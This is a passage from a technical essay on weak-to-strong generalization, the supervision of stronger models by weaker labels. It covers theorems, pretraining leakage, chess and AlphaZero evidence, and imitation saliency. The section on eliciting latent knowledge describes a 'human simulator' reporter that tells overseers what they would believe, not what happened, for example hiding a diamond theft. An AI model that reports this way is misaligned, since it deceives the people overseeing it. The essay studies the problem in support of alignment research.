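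Charikar and colleagues also relax their own assumptions. If the student can only approximate the target and sees a limited number of weak labels, the bound still holds apart from extra error terms, which shrink as the student's best possible approximation improves and the number of labels grows. In their synthetic tests, the gain almost exactly equalled the disagreement. They also tested predictions of molecular properties such as solubility, using a model of molecules called MolBERT as the student and much smaller, more briefly pretrained versions as supervisors. The gain again tracked the disagreement, though less exactly. On the lipophilicity data, the best student's error was 1.07, above the exact theorem's limit of 0.90 (the supervisor's error minus the disagreement), so the extra terms matter in practice.

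Another of their tests shows that size alone does not make a model strong. They pretrained a two-layer and an eight-layer network on less data, using five tasks with 250 examples each instead of ten tasks with 2,000. The smaller network learned the better representation. When it supervised the larger one, the disagreement between the two now measured how much accuracy the larger network lost.

The theorem is about numerical predictions, but most weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classification, with a different measure of disagreement. The guarantee requires an unusual training method in which the student combines several output layers, so it does not directly cover ordinary finetuning.

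### Latent concepts, and labels that only point

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about plain finetuning. They model the strong student as a mixture of concepts, each with its own way of answering questions, and the target is one of these concepts. Concept $k$ has weight $\alpha_k$, the probability that the student uses it when the prompt favours no concept. The weak supervisor uses the target concept but applies it badly, with either random noise or a systematic bias.

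If the supervisor is biased, finetuning on its labels cannot recover the target. A student that follows the labels closely learns the bias, one that stays close to its original state keeps mixing in the wrong concepts, and one in between does some of both. This is consistent with Charikar and colleagues because finetuning in this model can choose any linear function, including the supervisor's flawed one, so the student can copy the supervisor until their disagreement falls to zero.

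Somerstep and colleagues therefore restrict what the student can learn from the labels. In the idealised version, they replace the weak labels with the closest mixture of concepts that the student already has. This is the same geometric step as in the misfit theorem, applied to a smaller convex set. Nobody can list a language model's concepts, so in practice they prompt the strong model with some weakly labelled examples, which only have to indicate which concept to use, and have it answer other questions. They then finetune the strong model on those answers.

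Their theorem bounds the error that remains. The part due to choosing the wrong concept is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1-\alpha_*}{\alpha_*}\,e^{-n\rho}$$

where $\alpha_*$ is the target concept's weight, $n$ is the number of weak examples in the prompt, and $\rho$ is smaller for worse supervisors. The weight $\alpha_*$ works much like salience. If it drops from 10% to 0.01%, the fraction rises from 9 to 9,999, and it takes about $7/\rho$ more examples to compensate. For a noisy supervisor, when the ordinary variation in answers and the supervisor's added noise both have a variance of 1, $\rho$ is 1/32 and the cost is about 224 extra examples. A faint concept is therefore affordable in this model. A concept with a weight of zero is not, because the bound is then infinite for any number of examples.

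The theorem assumes that the supervisor's bias does not point towards any other concept in the mixture. If human mistakes resemble a concept that the strong model also has, as in the experiments on easily imitated errors, more examples could make the model favour that wrong concept more strongly.

In one test, weak models answered questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown other weak examples in its prompt, kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. Models finetuned directly on the weak answers learned the style but lost accuracy, and they lost more when the weak answers were worse. On a small version of TruthfulQA, with Llama 2 7B as supervisor, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.33 out of 10 for content and 7.99 for style after training on rewritten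 answers. It scored 3.79 for content and 8.42 for style with a method from Burns and colleagues that passes the labels through a model of intermediate strength.

On mathematics problems, plain finetuning often left GPT-3.5-Turbo worse than it was before. Training on rewritten answers improved it, but GPT-4o-mini gained little. Somerstep and colleagues count only improvements over the strong model before finetuning as success, which is a harder test than beating the supervisor. However, their tests provide little evidence about very small weights, because pirate talk and school mathematics are both common in human writing.

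### Hard patterns need easy company

So far we have assumed that the supervisor is equally unreliable on every case. A real supervisor understands some cases and not others, and this affects what the student can learn from its labels. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, divide the evidence in each case into easy patterns, which both the supervisor and the student can use, and hard patterns, which only the stronger student can use.

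Suppose a supervisor labelling film reviews recognises blunt words such as "terrible" but misses irony. A blunt word lets it correctly label a review that is also ironic. The student detects the irony and can learn from the correct label what irony implies. It can then classify reviews that contain only irony, which the supervisor cannot. The student learns nothing about irony from reviews that are only blunt, and the supervisor's labels for purely ironic reviews are close to guesses. The student can therefore learn the hard pattern only from reviews that are both blunt and ironic. Shin and colleagues call the share of such overlapping cases in the data the overlap density.

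The theorem bounds the student's error on cases with only the hard pattern. The bound depends on a number $c$, which measures how well the correctly labelled overlapping cases connect to the hard cases that the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose the supervisor is at chance on the hard cases. Suppose also that the student disagrees with it on half of those cases, agrees with it on all the correctly labelled overlapping cases, and gives similar cases the same answer. The bound then simplifies to $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.8, the student errs on at most 20% of the hard cases, compared with 50% for the supervisor. If $c$ is 0.3, the bound is 70%, which is too high to show that the student improves on the supervisor.

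Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, using the same pair of models as EleutherAI. The datasets don't mark which patterns each example contains, so the researchers had to estimate the overlap. They treated the supervisor's low-confidence cases as purely hard, and counted a confident case as overlapping if its representation resembled those of the hard cases. They then trained students on data with different proportions of estimated overlap. The students generally improved as the proportion rose. They could do worse than their supervisors when there was very little overlap, and could approach the strong ceiling when there was a lot.

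Part of that improvement may come from cleaner labels, because raising the proportion of overlapping cases also removes purely hard cases, whose labels are the worst. Shin and colleagues partly addressed this with a synthetic experiment that kept 100 easy and 100 hard cases in the training data and added overlapping ones five at a time. Most of the gain was on purely hard test cases, as the theory predicts.

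Overlap is a property of the training cases, and salience can't make up for a lack of it if the student has to learn from the labels what a pattern implies. A student that has already learned what irony implies is better off, because it only has to learn from the labels that the task is about a reviewer's opinion.

### What pretraining contributes

The models above take the student's representation as given. Two papers from May 2026 study what pretraining must provide for weak labels to work.

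*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the target concept as a direction in a space with a very large number of dimensions, $d$. The right answer for a case depends only on its position along that direction. The student has to find this direction, starting from the one it learned in pretraining. The paper models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled data vary most.

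In a large space, a randomly chosen direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the target. Yao and colleagues consider concepts without any simple linear or quadratic trend that could guide the search. If the number of examples is proportional to $d$, a student with a random start makes essentially no progress towards such a concept, even with correct labels. A student that starts within a certain region around the target, however, is pulled closer despite its supervisor's bias. After $T$ training steps its expected squared distance from the target is at most

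$$q_T\,(2-2\tau) + (1-q_T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

apart from a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. Here $q_T$ starts at 1 and falls as training continues, and $2-2\tau$ is the squared distance at the edge of the region. The second bracket is where progress stalls. It grows with the supervisor's bias $\phi$ and with the noise of training ($\delta$ is the step size and $G$ the size of the noise), and it shrinks with $\mu$, the strength of the pull towards the target.

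The result requires that the pretraining data vary noticeably more along one direction than along others, that this direction lie close to the target, that the supervisor's bias be limited, and that the training steps be small. The guarantee covers only starting directions within a small angle of the target, between 0.6° and 6.1° for the functions checked, although simulations succeeded from as far as about 50° away. The result also bounds only the student's distance from the target, so it implies that the student is better than the supervisor only if the supervisor's distance is greater than that bound.

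Yao and colleagues then ran weak-to-strong training on copies of two language models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Supervisors with about a billion parameters labelled which replies were more helpful or harmless. Students made from roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia failed to beat their supervisor. With later copies, the students' accuracy rose, then levelled off and fluctuated. Students were also more accurate when a linear probe could read the concept more reliably from the pretrained model, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness.

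That correlation is less informative than it looks. The students in this experiment were linear layers on a frozen model, so a linear probe trained on correct labels is nearly the same as their strong ceiling, and we would expect students with higher ceilings to score higher. The experiment also cannot separate the concept's salience from everything else that pretraining improves.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student whose representation changes during training. The student must learn to predict a score, called the reward, which is a sum of several tasks that each depend on one direction. Pretraining has identified the small subspace that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. For example, it might have identified roughly which features bear on politeness, but not how to weigh them. The student generates cases mostly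 in the target task's subspace, a small supervisor specialised in that task scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores.

Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the student's neurons then align closely with the target direction. The number of cases required grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the much larger dimension of the whole space. Pretraining has already narrowed the search to the subspace, so the weak scores are only needed to find the direction within it. Awano and Suzuki suggest that this may also explain why Burns and colleagues got better results after extra training on task-related text, since such training would concentrate the student's cases on the relevant subspace.

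In simulations with 1,024 dimensions and a useful subspace of 128 dimensions, weak supervision brought suitably initialised neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 with the target after 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for another task kept their original direction. Ordinary finetuning on correct labels had not finished learning the target after 20 million steps, and it had turned the other task's neurons towards the target. The comparison favours weak supervision, though, because only the weakly supervised student was trained on cases from the useful subspace.

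"Weak-to-strong generalization" also has a different meaning here, in which the student surpasses its supervisor by learning the specialised task while keeping abilities that the supervisor never had. The supervisor's own alignment limits the guaranteed accuracy on the target task. The result therefore explains how weak scores can elicit a feature, but not why a student would make fewer mistakes than its supervisor on the same task.

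### Gains without pretraining

Pretraining is not strictly necessary for a student to outperform its supervisor. In Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the two are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same rule with no penalty and no early stopping. The student can still do better if it trains on a suitable number of weak labels. With too few it learns too little of the target, and with too many it can reproduce the supervisor's noise. With a number in between, the limited data acts as a filter, much like the penalty in the toy example. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which language models also lost their advantage as the number of labels from the supervisor grew.

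Other gains come from extra width. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose internal features are random and never trained. For some targets, a wide student's error scales as the square of its supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the student learns at the best possible rate even though its supervisor stops improving with more data.

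These students succeed without pretraining because the useful signal and the supervisor's errors happen to lie in different parts of the representation, and limited data, width or training time removes more of the errors than of the signal. Pretraining can also produce this separation, and is probably the main way it arises for the complicated concepts in language tasks.

### A concept that no human text contains

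In these formulas, the scale $s_t$, the weight $\alpha_*$ and the starting angle have the same effect whether the student learned the concept from human explanations, as a by-product of prediction or through reinforcement learning. Experiments by Charikar and colleagues illustrate this to a limited extent. The gain followed the disagreement even when the tasks were random functions of random numbers, and when the model was MolBERT, which had been pretrained on molecules. According to the theory, weak labels could therefore elicit a concept that no human has written about, as long as the student represents it strongly enough.

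The theory does not establish how likely a concept that humans lack is to be prominent in a language model. Most concepts might become prominent because of the human text in the training data. In the theoretical model of Yao and colleagues, for example, the target has to lie close to the direction along which the pretraining data vary most, and a concept that humans lack may account for very little of the variation in what they write.

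Human text contains many misconceptions, so a student may represent its human raters' mistakes very well. If it also represents the superhuman concept only weakly, it is like the third student in the table, which agreed with the target less often than its supervisor did.

Even if a concept is prominent, the labels may contain little information about it. For example, the assistant that writes a million lines of code might detect a dangerous flaw that its raters cannot see. If programs with the flaw sometimes crash during testing, raters will mark those programs as bad, and the assistant can connect the flaw with the label. If the flaw never coincides with anything the raters notice, their labels contain no information about it. The assistant would then apply the concept only if it already understood that a question about safety covers such flaws.

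## Whether human-written data makes elicitation look easy

The theory does not determine how much language models' strong representations of the tested concepts depend on human writing. Burns and colleagues called this problem pretraining leakage and asked for more systematic work on it.

### The argument from leakage

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The pretraining data contain examples of people performing the tasks used in the experiments.
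2. Training on such examples makes an ability easier to elicit later.
3. Pretraining data will contain no examples of superhuman performance.
4. So the experiments make elicitation look easier than it will be for superhuman abilities.

Even if the argument is sound, it leaves open how misleading the results are. The experiments would still be a good guide to superhuman models if examples of the task raised PGR from 0.45 to 0.50, but almost useless if they raised it from 0.05 to 0.50.

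Premise 1 is very plausible, but outsiders can't check it for most of the tasks because OpenAI has not published the GPT-4 pretraining data. Burns and colleagues describe the relevant data only for chess. For the language tasks, they rely on what one would expect to find online. The 22 language datasets all come from papers published in 2021 or earlier, so the pretraining data could also have included copies of some test questions.

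Premise 3 is less secure than it looks, because text can record machines doing things that no human can do. Games between chess programs playing far above human level are easy to find online. Later language models will also train on text that earlier ones wrote, so a model could learn from examples of an ability that was new in its predecessor. The premise holds best for the first system that has a given ability. It also holds fairly well for judgements that nobody can check, because the text wouldn't indicate which of the machine's answers were right.

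That leaves premise 2, for which Burns and colleagues offer only an intuition.

### Four kinds of exposure

A model can meet a task in its pretraining data in several ways, and premise 2 is more plausible for some of them than for others. Suppose the task is to judge whether a program is safe to run. The data might contain:

- **The test items.** The model trained on the very program in the test, together with the right verdict, and can simply recall it.
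- **Human performance of the task.** People review other programs and say which are safe.
- **Talk that uses the concept.** A textbook explains why certain kinds of code are dangerous, without judging any particular program.
- **Raw data that reveal the concept.** Programs appear alongside records of crashes and break-ins, so a model that learns to predict the records may work out what dangerous programs have in common. People need not have a word for it.

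For a superhuman task, the training data would lack the first two, or contain them only at human quality. It might still include a lot of raw data and some discussion that uses a cruder version of the concept. The argument from leakage therefore depends on human performance making a concept salient in a way that the other material can't. If raw data is enough, the concept could be salient even if premise 3 is true.

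The precautions against remembered answers in Anthropic's study with automated researchers deal only with the test items.

A high score on a familiar task does not by itself show that exposure inflated PGR. In the OpenAI experiments, the weak supervisor had the same pretraining data as the student, so human examples may have raised its score and the ceiling's as well as the student's. PGR is the fraction of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers, and it rises only if exposure helps a student trained on poor labels more than one trained on correct labels. That would be expected if exposure makes a concept salient, since a model that needs hardly any guidance loses little when the guidance is bad.

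The OpenAI results for different tasks partly fit the argument. The language datasets were public and had high PGRs, while the dataset of ChatGPT reply comparisons was proprietary and had the lowest. But people's preferences between replies are also less clear-cut than answers to science questions, and Burns and colleagues trained the models differently in the two settings. A better test needs a student that has never trained on examples of the task.

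### Image models that trained without labels

Burns and colleagues ran one small experiment of this kind, using photographs. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on correct labels. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that uses photographs without labels or captions. It trains a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. This training does not involve naming what is in the picture, and nobody can prompt the network for a name afterwards.

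The task was to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into its 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs, and the experimenters fitted a linear probe to each student's activations using those labels. They then tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of them. The smaller student, a ResNet-50, reached 60.7%, and its ceiling with correct labels was 63.7%. The larger student, a vision transformer, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs are therefore

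$$\frac{60.7-56.6}{63.7-56.6}=\frac{4.1}{7.1}\approx 0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}\approx 0.42$$

Burns and colleagues report them as 57.8% and 41.5%. The larger student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of a much wider gap.

These students had not trained on test answers, examples of anyone classifying pictures, or discussion of the categories. Training on raw data was enough for a flawed supervisor to elicit the categories, which refutes the strongest version of premise 2, that a model must have trained on examples of the task being done. The weaker version, that such examples help, remains possible because the experiment had no comparable student that had seen them. One could test it by pretraining a similar network on captioned photographs, choosing a version with the same ceiling, and checking whether it performs better than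 these students after training on AlexNet's labels.

A second limit is that people influenced the data. They defined the categories, took the photographs and chose them for the collection. DINO's training pictures also came from ImageNet. A photograph in a category such as "beagle" usually has a beagle near the middle, so two crops of it tend to show parts of the same dog. A network that learns to match crops is therefore likely to represent what kind of object a photograph shows. People had in effect arranged the raw data around the concepts in the test, which they could not do for a concept they lack.

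The number of categories probably made the task easier too. A supervisor that is right 56.6% of the time on yes-or-no questions is hardly better than a coin toss. With 1,000 categories, chance is 0.1%, so labels with the same accuracy contain a lot of information. AlexNet's mistakes about beagles can be spread over several other breeds. As long as "beagle" remains its most common answer for beagles, a student that already groups beagles together can learn the right name for the group.

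### Molecules

MolBERT, the molecule model in the experiments by Charikar and colleagues, is further from human concepts because it is used to predict physical quantities that chemists measure, such as solubility. Chemists can think about solubility, but a molecule's solubility doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, whereas the boundary between two ImageNet categories partly does.

Since MolBERT learned from molecules and still outperformed its supervisors, weak-to-strong generalization does not seem to require pretraining on human prose. The student did still need decent labels. On the lipophilicity data, its mean squared error was 1.24 with the smallest supervisor and 1.07 with the largest, although its representation was the same. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses MolBERT as its strong model for molecules.

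Leakage is still possible here, in a different form. The title of the paper that introduced MolBERT mentions "domain-relevant auxiliary tasks". If these included estimating chemical properties, MolBERT was pretrained on something close to the test. It would then be more like a language model trained on science questions and answers than like DINO.

### Chess, where exposure was not enough

Burns and colleagues know a good deal about the chess data their models had trained on. The GPT-4 pretraining data included chess games recorded as lists of moves, and all the players were rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. The test used puzzles from lichess.org. Each input listed the moves leading to a position, in the same notation as the pretraining games, and the model had to write the best next move.

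PGR on the puzzles was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, although Premise 2 might lead one to expect good results. The students had trained on many games by competent players, and the puzzles looked like the pretraining data. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. With the smallest supervisors, the students' accuracy hardly changed with their size while the ceiling kept rising, so larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

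Some students did worse after training on a much weaker model's labels than the same model had done before any finetuning. PGR hides this kind of loss because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, its student 30%, and the ceiling model 60%. The PGR is 0.25, which looks like modest success. If the untrained model could already solve 35%, however, the weak labels did harm. (These figures are invented.)

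So a model can have plenty of exposure to a task and show real ability when prompted, yet still gain little from a weak supervisor. This is compatible with premise 2, since the chess results might have been even worse without exposure to the games.

One could also object that the games were less like the puzzles than they seem. They record the moves that people chose, which were often not the best ones, whereas a puzzle requires the model to find the best move. A model that predicts a club player's next move very accurately will sometimes predict a blunder.

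The comparison with the language tasks has other problems:

- The language models chose between yes and no, while the chess models had to write a move, and a position often has dozens of legal ones.
- The language labels were probabilities, so the student could tell when its supervisor was unsure. Each chess label was only the supervisor's most likely move.
- The chess students went through their training data five times, and the language students twice. The language experiments also stopped training early if agreement with the weak labels on held-out cases stopped improving, which the chess experiments did not do.

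The extra training gave chess students more chances to learn their supervisors' mistakes. But it is unlikely to explain the decline with size, because the larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than the smaller ones did.

Bootstrapping improved the chess results considerably. In this method, a small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models. PGR rose, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept increasing with student size instead of levelling off. The final student had the same pretraining with and without the chain, so exposure cannot explain the difference. The chain did use more data than the direct method, since each link used 50,000 new puzzles, but the size of the step from supervisor to student still seems to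 matter a lot in chess. Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on preferences between replies, where a larger gap between the models had not lowered PGR.

### Prompting and finetuning

The chess results are also relevant to Burns and colleagues' conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. A chess puzzle written as a list of moves is ideal for prompting because it looks like the games in the pretraining data, and the model only has to continue it. Prompted accuracy improved with model size and was sometimes higher than accuracy after finetuning on very weak labels.

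We would expect this result if the conjecture were right, but poor labels could have harmed the students whatever their pretraining data contained. A better test would compare prompting and finetuning on two tasks of similar difficulty, one common in the pretraining data and one absent from it. If the conjecture is right, performance should drop more for prompting than for finetuning on the absent task. The DINO experiment provides at most half of this comparison, because it shows that training on weak labels can work without exposure to the task in pretraining, but its models can't be prompted.

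Some methods, including Internal Coherence Maximization and the best-documented of the automated researchers' methods, start from the student's own prompted answers. If the conjecture is right, their success on human-level tasks is a particularly poor guide to whether they would work on superhuman ones.

### Human concepts in a system that trained on no human games

Weak-to-strong experiments measure elicitation, but one can also ask where salient concepts come from and whether a model needs human-made data to have human concepts at all. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays chess, Go and shogi, offers a way to test whether such data are necessary, because it never trains on human games. It starts with random parameters and plays against itself. Its neural network learns to predict the winner and the moves that a search through possible continuations will favour, and the improved network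 then plays the next games. With the search, AlphaZero plays far better than any human.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts that chess players use. They asked whether earlier studies had found human concepts in neural networks only because those networks had trained on human-made data.

They took many of their concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose designers had written separate formulas for features such as king safety, piece mobility and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. For each concept, they calculated the correct value in positions from a large archive of games, then fitted linear probes to predict it from AlphaZero's activations at all 20 layers and at many points in its training. They typically trained each probe on 100,000 positions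 and tested it on up to 30,000 others.

As checks, they trained a second set of probes to predict the concepts from the raw description of the board alone, and a third set to predict random numbers from the activations. If the ordinary probes had succeeded only because 16,384 activations per layer can fit almost anything, the third set would have succeeded too.

Many of the concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the board. Playing to win had evidently led the network to compute them, or something close to them. Many appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run followed much the same course. Early on, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only later. However, the match with human concepts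 was incomplete, and the probes could not reconstruct most of them perfectly.

A network can therefore learn the concept of king safety without training on anything a human wrote or played. The network apparently came to represent it because it helps to predict who will win. A language model might similarly learn a concept because it helps to predict text. A model trained by reinforcement learning to write working programs has a goal more like AlphaZero's, and might learn what makes programs fail even if nobody has ever explained it.

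These results are weaker evidence that elicitation would be easy. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on correct values for every position, whereas a weak supervisor would get many wrong. The positions came from human games, so the probes might do worse on the unusual positions AlphaZero reaches in self-play. The researchers also measured only correlation, so they did not establish that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose moves. They found concepts that people already had because those were the ones they looked for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead looks in AlphaZero for concepts that are new to chess players.

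### Removing a concept from the pretraining data

The image experiment shows that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without examples of human performance, and the chess results show that such examples do not guarantee a high PGR. But the leakage argument depends on how much these examples help when they are present, which neither result measures.

The study of training checkpoints by Yao and colleagues comes a little closer, because it follows the same model as its exposure grows. A linear probe's performance at reading the concept predicted the students' success better than the pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text in general. This suggests that the particular concept matters, beyond overall ability. But a later checkpoint has trained on more of everything, including human answers, talk about helpfulness, and raw data, so we can't tell from the study which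 of them made the concept readable.

A direct test would pretrain two models that differ only in whether the data contain people performing the task. For the second model, the experimenters would delete those examples and put in an equal amount of unrelated text. Both models would then train on the same weak labels. None of the experiments described above does this. The test would need some care, because deleting the examples could make the model worse at the task as well as making its ability harder to elicit. Here are some invented results:

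| Pretraining data | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60% | 81% | 90% | 0.7 |
| Filtered, first possible result | 60% | 67% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Filtered, second possible result | 60% | 66% | 90% | 0.2 |

The student does much worse in both filtered cases than it did with complete data, so its accuracy alone would hardly distinguish them. In the first case, the model has lost much of its ability, but weak labels elicit the same share of what remains, which would be evidence against premise 2. In the second, correct labels still elicit the full ability but weak labels no longer do, as premise 2 predicts.

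This test would be very hard to run for most concepts in the language datasets. People correct one another in almost every kind of writing, so experimenters could hardly delete every example of someone judging whether a claim is true. Deleting most of them would also remove a lot of knowledge about other subjects. The test is more practical for a narrow skill with its own notation, such as chess or a rare programming language. Experimenters could also delete different kinds of exposure separately, for instance by training one model on chess books without the games and another on games without the commentary.

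An easier version of this experiment could use AlphaZero, which was trained without human data, so nothing would need to be filtered out. McGrath and colleagues already had the network, a set of concepts and the correct value of each concept in every position. One could fit the same probes on a much weaker chess program's estimates of those values, and check whether the probes' predictions were closer to the correct values than the estimates were. One could then repeat this on a network with the same architecture that had learned chess from human games. If weak labels worked much better on the second network, and probes fitted on correct values did equally well on both, human data would have made the concepts easier to elicit with weak labels but no easier to find with correct ones.

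Even a clear result would apply most directly to concepts chess players already have, and it would depend on the kind of mistakes the weak program made. A network trained on human games might represent typical human misjudgements well. If the weak program made the same misjudgements, human data could make elicitation harder.

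## When another concept is more salient than the target

Weak labels always fit more than one concept. Suppose a supervisor judges 1,000 claims, half of them true, and gets 80% right. A student that sorts the claims by truth will agree with 800 of the labels. A student that sorts them by something unrelated, such as the author's politics, will agree with about 500. A student that predicts what the supervisor would say, mistakes included, can agree with all 1,000. Finetuning rewards agreement, so the third student scores best, although its PGR is zero.

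Which concept the student learns depends partly on how salient the alternatives are. Even if the target is fairly salient, the student can instead learn a concept that is more salient or fits the labels better. The supervisor's own judgement may be more salient than the target and also fit the labels better.

### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, described this problem two years before the OpenAI experiments. In its example, an AI system operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. The system has learned to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it picks sequences whose predicted videos look good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might end with the diamond stolen and a convincing fake in its place.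 The video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the system presumably has to represent the theft somewhere.

To ask the system whether the diamond is still there, Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. People train the reporter on videos simple enough that they are sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training.

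The **direct translator** puts the predictor's own representation of what happened into human terms. The **human simulator** predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and answers with that. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the difference between reporting what the person should believe and what the person would believe. The two always agree on simple videos. But if a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

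Both reporters fit perfect labels equally well, but the human simulator fits flawed labels better because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside, since the problem is serious enough without them, but the labels in weak-to-strong training normally contain mistakes.

Better data helps only up to a point. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. A human operator exploits one and labels the resulting video correctly. A human observer who checks only three others would find nothing wrong and label it incorrectly. Training on the operator's labels therefore penalises a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a person who checks all hundred. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. People could use AI assistants to learn more physics, but Christiano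 and colleagues argue that training a network to predict well may take far fewer resources than teaching people what it has learned.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a different approach, which rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. For example, the diamond might be safe in one world, while in another a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The videos are identical, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, but the direct translator can answer differently. Sensitivity alone isn't enough, because a reporter could also react to some difference between the worlds that has nothing to do with the diamond.

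These arguments show that a human simulator is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, and they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible way it could fail. Finding out how often real students imitate their supervisors requires experiments.

### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues call this "imitation saliency" and list it with pretraining leakage as the two main differences between their experiments and the real problem of supervising superhuman models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because pretraining on human text rewards this. A superhuman target might not appear anywhere in that text. The student would then represent the error strongly and the target weakly, like the third student in the ridge regression example.

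The OpenAI students were in a more favourable position. Their pretraining had taught them a lot about human judgement, but not how a much smaller language model answers science questions, so the choice of supervisor may have made the rival concept less salient. Pretraining leakage may also have made the target more salient than it will be for superhuman tasks. Both differences would lead us to overestimate how well students will generalize on those tasks.

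The students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which is only possible if they copied some of its mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the reward modelling task typically rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and by 15 points on the language tasks, though identifying that moment requires correct labels. These students seem to have learned the intended concept first and the supervisor's errors later.

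However, Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was wrong, larger students gave its answer less often than smaller ones did. They call this surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to memorise mistakes and the training objective rewarded it for doing so.

There are at least two possible explanations for this. The truth may be more salient in larger models, so they learn it instead of the errors, or one model's mistakes may be hard for another to predict. Burns and colleagues suggest the second, at least when the finetuning data are limited, and cite earlier research in which models matched other models' predictions poorly even when they had the capacity to do better. The first explanation would be good news for superhuman models, provided the target is salient in them too. The second would not, because language models have already been trained to predict people's mistakes.

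### Equally accurate labels, different errors

Burns and colleagues constructed artificial supervisors to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Each supervisor was a linear probe fitted to only some of a medium-sized model's activations on the SciQ science questions. The student was a probe with access to all the activations, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on them.

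Next they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisors'. The student was now much more accurate than its labels, because it could not predict which ones were wrong. In a third version, they took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations and added random errors. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, which means it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

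They then tried something similar with full finetuning on the language tasks, using several sets of labels that all had the same error rate as the real weak supervisor. The sets placed the errors on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or the questions it got right with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between these sets. When the errors were on the longest questions, the student very quickly began to copy them, whereas with random errors it often kept improving throughout training.

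A student model can therefore overcome random errors easily, but human errors are not random. A rule like "wrong whenever the text is long" may be fairly realistic, since a tired reviewer could misjudge the longest answers. The shared blind spots that Bowkis and colleagues worry about would also produce a pattern of errors that a capable student could learn.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended each question with a sentence that said the writer thought the answer was correct or incorrect, matching the weak label, and asked what the model thought. The student could match its training labels perfectly by repeating the stated opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, a training objective designed to discourage imitation, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

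This setup is harsher than anything a real student would face, because a student trained by people has to predict their mistakes from the content of a case and will sometimes predict wrongly. But the better it gets at predicting people, the closer it comes to being given their answers. The experiment also shows that capability alone does not protect a student. These were the same models that had recovered much more of the gap on the original questions, and they presumably still represented the right answers.

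### Rewarding the student for its own confidence

The confidence loss, which raised median PGR to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models, changes the target that the student trains towards:

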